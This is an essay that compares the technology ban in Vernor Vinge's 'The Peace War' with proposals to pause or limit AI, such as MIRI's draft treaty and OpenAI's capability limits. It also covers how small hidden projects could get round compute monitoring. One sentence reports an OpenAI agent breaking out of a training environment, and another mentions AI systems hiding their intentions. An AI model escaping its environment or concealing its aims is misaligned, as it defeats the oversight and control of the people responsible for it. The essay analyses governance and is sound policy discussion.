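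Before the disappearance, the world had been free of the Authority for well over a century, and technology was advancing faster and faster. A reader commenting on Jo Walton's review, *Murder in deep time* (2009), gives an example but warns that the details may be wrong. One couple spent their life savings on the best equipment for the journey. Another couple left a few months later with far better equipment, bought as ordinary supplies from a neighbourhood shop.

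The survivors argue about what happened. Some suspect an alien attack, some think mankind destroyed itself, and others believe that people became something greater than human. Vinge never reveals which is right. Walton writes that everyone disappeared in a singularity, and Vinge gave this reading some support when he told Marshall that the novel is about intelligence amplification. A defender of the Authority could still point out that mankind lasted through fifty years of prohibition and was gone after less than two centuries of freedom. Someone on the Tinkers' side could reply that the missing people may be better off than anyone before them.

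In his essay, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030, but in the novels it arrives, if that is what arrived, about two hundred years later, probably because of the plagues and the Authority's ban. This suggests that he could imagine a ban working for a while if it came with a catastrophe. He may simply have needed the time for his plot. He told Marshall that science fiction writers use big disasters to slow progress so that they can still tell stories on a human scale.

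### The Prometheus Awards

Libertarian readers took up these books early, though with some complaints. The Libertarian Futurist Society, whose newsletter printed Vinge's 1987 letter, has presented the Prometheus Award every year since 1982. According to the science fiction news site File 770, the award goes to works that dramatise the conflict between liberty and power, expose the abuses of coercive government or champion individual rights. The Libertarian Futurist Society (1985) summed up its values as "cooperation rather than coercion".

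"The Peace War" was one of five finalists for the Prometheus Best Novel award in 1985. Victoria Varga's review of the finalists for the newsletter, *Is there a Winner this Year?* (1985), called it one of the best, plausible and exciting, with authentic science and richly detailed cultures. But she found the conclusion "a crushing disappointment" because the victors hope to restore American democracy. The members then voted for "None of the Above", which has never won in any other year, according to Stoddard's *An Appreciation of No Award, the 1985 Prometheus Best Novel choice*.

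Vinge did much better afterwards. The table shows his record. Most of the reasons for praise come from Grossberg's *The late great Vernor Vinge* (2024), a tribute on the society's blog.

| Year | Honour | What the society's writers valued |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Finalist, "The Peace War" | Scientists fighting an anti-technological tyranny |
| 1987 | Best Novel, "Marooned in Realtime" | A look back at an age when libertarian values had triumphed |
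| 2000 | Best Novel, "A Deepness in the Sky" | The threat from centralised power, and trade as a civilising force |
| 2004 | Hall of Fame, "The Ungoverned" | A plausible and fully libertarian society |
| 2007 | Hall of Fame, "True Names" | Hackers who take up a new virtual-reality technology out of curiosity or for profit, with the US government as their adversary |
| 2014 | Lifetime achievement | Foresight about technology and its effects |

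Grossberg dates the honour for "True Names", a 1981 story about computer hackers, to 2004 as well, which appears to be a slip.

These readers valued Vinge for showing free people doing well and central power doing harm, which fairly describes much of his fiction. His non-fiction fits their view less well. He thought states would fail to stop dangerous technology, but also that progress would put terrible weapons within reach of private individuals. He had no worked-out libertarian answer to that problem, and "The Ungoverned" has no answer to Jake Schwartz's bomb.

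## Do the stories tell us anything about pausing or governing AI?

Hardly anyone has applied these two stories to AI policy. One exception is Mitchell Porter, who brought up "The Peace War" in an online discussion about small groups using AI to kill everyone else. Porter calls the Authority's motive "very Hobbesian", because its leaders believe they must stay supreme at any cost or something worse will happen. He thinks a great power with an overwhelming lead in AI probably wouldn't exterminate its rivals, but might permanently take high technology away from them. The heads of a company might also come to rule, as in the novel, where the conquerors come from a single laboratory and overthrow their own government along with the rest.

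Porter compares AI to the bobble, the weapon that puts a small group in charge. He doesn't compare the Authority's ban on technology to a ban on AI, and nobody else seems to have published that comparison either. What follows is therefore an inference from the stories and the policy documents, not a view expressed by Vinge or any of the policy writers.

### The proposals

The most detailed plan for an AI pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty against building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers could build such a system safely, which could take decades.

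The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join later. The two founders would sit on an executive council that decides unanimously, and a technical body under it would carry out inspections. The main limits apply to training, the computation that produces a new model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval and inspectors above that, and could not exceed 10²⁴. This limit is severe, because by 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

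Large training runs need a lot of specialised chips, so inspectors would mostly watch the chips. Anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. Members would also forbid research into much better algorithms for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. People could keep using existing AI, and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who still tried to build superintelligence and, if those failed, use cyberattacks or military strikes.

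In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose something much looser. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they want limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

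That is a little harsh. According to Constantin, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a training environment. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who didn't think any lab could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that these workers had asked Washington to help with a slowdown plan, whereas the Tinkers never asked the Authority for anything like this.

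### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Some critics of an AI pause fear that it would lead to something like the Peace Authority. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that enforcing a long ban would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

The argument is that a country breaking the ban might become enormously rich, and governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the prize is much smaller. A lasting ban would therefore need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published papers. Eventually the enforcer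 would have to watch ordinary computers and censor ordinary research.

A short pause avoids most of this, but it may not stay short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators who demanded proof that an AI system was safe might wait decades for it, especially if the system could hide its intentions.

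In their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a ban under which nobody could own more than eight advanced chips without oversight. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects on libertarian grounds, calling the ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

The best reply is that many countries have held back technologies without becoming police states. No reactor now running in the United States began construction between 1978 and 2013, largely because regulation made new ones uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped most research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Western regulators have almost eliminated vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky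 and Soares's book, adds that private companies are not allowed to enrich uranium without government oversight, even though the cheap energy would be useful.

These cases show that a ban needn't be total or brutal to work. But these technologies were easier to give up, because an electricity company that can't build a reactor can burn gas, and few countries feared that a rival would overtake them through geoengineering. If Vinge was right about the competitive advantage of automation, AI is more like a weapon, and the record of restraining weapons is mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them. Most of the successful restraints have lasted about fifty years so far, about as long as the Authority's ban.

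Preventing an invention is also easier than stopping people from copying one. Most new technology comes from a few places with the right people and money, and if regulation crushes such a place, the work often doesn't reappear elsewhere. This favours banning AI systems that nobody has built yet, but it doesn't help with those that already exist.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. The Authority's founders also justified their powers by pointing to a greater danger. The argument for a treaty could still be right, but this similarity makes the exact extent of the powers important.

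### The Authority's ban and the draft treaty

| | Peace Authority | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | It asks nobody and rules by threat | Governments sign, and can leave after a year's notice |
| Breadth | High-energy devices and biology at least; electronics largely free | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What the enforcer keeps | Bobbles, engines and fuel | Chips and existing models, open to inspection |
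| Detection | Probably by looking for large power sources | Chip records, power use, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and spies |
| The hidden rival | An old man and an apprentice who need little energy | A group with few chips and much better algorithms |

The treaty does much better on consent, but only for countries that want it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, accepts that members may have to use military force against a state determined to pursue superintelligence, and urges them to make this clear beforehand. For such a state, the treaty would be enforced relinquishment. A member that left the treaty would in practice still be subject to the ban, because it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could no longer pursue superintelligence.

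The drafters do restrict the use of force. Members would have to explain an attack publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the project had stopped. The council would then review the attack. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the arrangement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent shared threat. The Authority had no allies to restrain it. Still, the council would begin with two members, both superpowers, which might not reassure a small country much.

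Those two members would keep their chips. The Authority had no rival to keep it alert, but under the treaty two governments that distrust each other would inspect each other. The technical body would test new models so that it could update the limits, and members would review the whole agreement every three years. Complacency therefore seems less likely, but cheating might be more tempting, because a country that still had its chips could break out quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the existing chips and chip factories were gone. They left the chips alone so that people could keep using today's AI.

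The Authority's worst oversight, apart from misunderstanding bobbles, was to leave algorithms alone. MIRI's drafters would control them too, but that would mean intruding further into private research than the Authority ever does in Santa Ynez. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the rest. Chips are much easier to control than algorithms, which people can develop without a factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and the machines for making them come only from the Dutch company ASML. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* warns that restraint which nobody can verify becomes "a question of trust rather than engineering".

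### Could a small project overtake the enforcer?

A hidden AI project would have to make do with few chips, as Naismith makes do with little energy, and for now this looks difficult. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about two years at half speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

This could change quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so at that rate a job that needs sixteen of them today would fit on one home computer in about four years. Progress can also be sudden, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Joseph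 Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that people may eventually train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the treaty's ceiling.

The drafters want to ban research for this reason, and the ban would probably slow the trend a good deal. Money and talent would move to other fields, and a hidden group couldn't openly recruit, publish or run large experiments. The Tinkers had it easier, because they could sell their gadgets at a bazaar and learn from one another.

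Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how fast others catch up. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best public proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in cybersecurity.

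This shows how little time one country would gain by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kimi is Chinese, so Raschka's comparison suggests that the figure may now be closer to three, although American labs may have stronger models that they haven't released. The comparison doesn't show that a Naismith could catch up, since companies with plenty of chips make the leading open models.

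A later treaty could stop new training runs, but governments also couldn't recall open models already copied to private computers. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained a model that was dangerous just to run, or that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. If governments sign later, a hidden group could start from more capable models.

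### Buterin, Bostrom and the armed farmer

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid choosing between an Authority and a free-for-all. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires how Buterin's essay of that year combines ideas that people often think conflict. Buterin argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, better indoor air and secure software. Where defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves without a powerful state. He doesn't rule out central control completely, and in 2025 he discussed a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as an emergency measure.

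The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, published in 2019, gives a reason to doubt Buterin's hope. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been harmless or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world in which physics allows anyone to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably do it, and defenders would have to stop every one of them. Bostrom thinks such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear.

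Scher and colleagues' view of AI is closer to Bostrom's. They think AI will probably help someone make at least one weapon that is cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, perhaps a biological one. Even where defence could eventually win, as in computer security, attackers may have better tools until someone repairs the important systems.

Jake Schwartz, a private citizen who helps to stop an army, is better evidence for Bostrom's side than for Buterin's. His lasers and rockets are mostly defensive, as Buterin would want, since they fire at whatever crosses his fence. But his bomb kills neighbours who never agreed to the risk, and an attacker could have used it equally well. Bostrom worries that terrible weapons like this may end up with private people whom nobody inspects.

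Schwartz's example doesn't fully support Bostrom's conclusion, though. His arsenal was expensive, his bomb is small, and Kansas survives. A black ball would be cheaper and far more destructive. The plagues in "The Peace War" are much closer to one, and if Schwartz had kept a plague in his cellar instead, his neighbours' right to lynch him afterwards would have done little good.

The bobble is a harder case for Buterin than the bomb, because it looks like the perfect defensive technology, yet the Authority conquers the world with it. Real defences are rarely so easy to use for attack, but software that finds security holes is somewhat similar, since a company can use it to repair its systems and a thief can use it to break into them.

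### What a story can prove

All these comparisons depend on details Vinge made up. If he had let the early bobbles last five hundred years, the Authority might have stayed in power for centuries. He also made its founders a secretive group from one laboratory, gave Naismith a brilliant apprentice, and had Schwartz's bomb frighten the generals, though it could have enraged them instead. Yudkowsky, whose institute produced the draft treaty, warned in a 2007 essay against generalising from fictional evidence, because an author doesn't choose events based on how likely they are.

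Reading more novels wouldn't solve the problem. A ban that quietly works makes a dull plot, and so do regulations that make reactors slightly more expensive every year. Fiction about forbidden technology is therefore likely to contain far more rebels and tyrants than real attempts to restrict technology do.

A novel can still show planners an easily overlooked way to fail, as long as each step could plausibly follow from the one before. An enforcer could misunderstand the technology it controls, and inventors could get around a ban by working in a field it doesn't cover. We need other evidence to judge how often this would happen. The threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training is much better evidence about hidden AI projects than Naismith's story is, but even that figure comes from years when nobody had banned the research.
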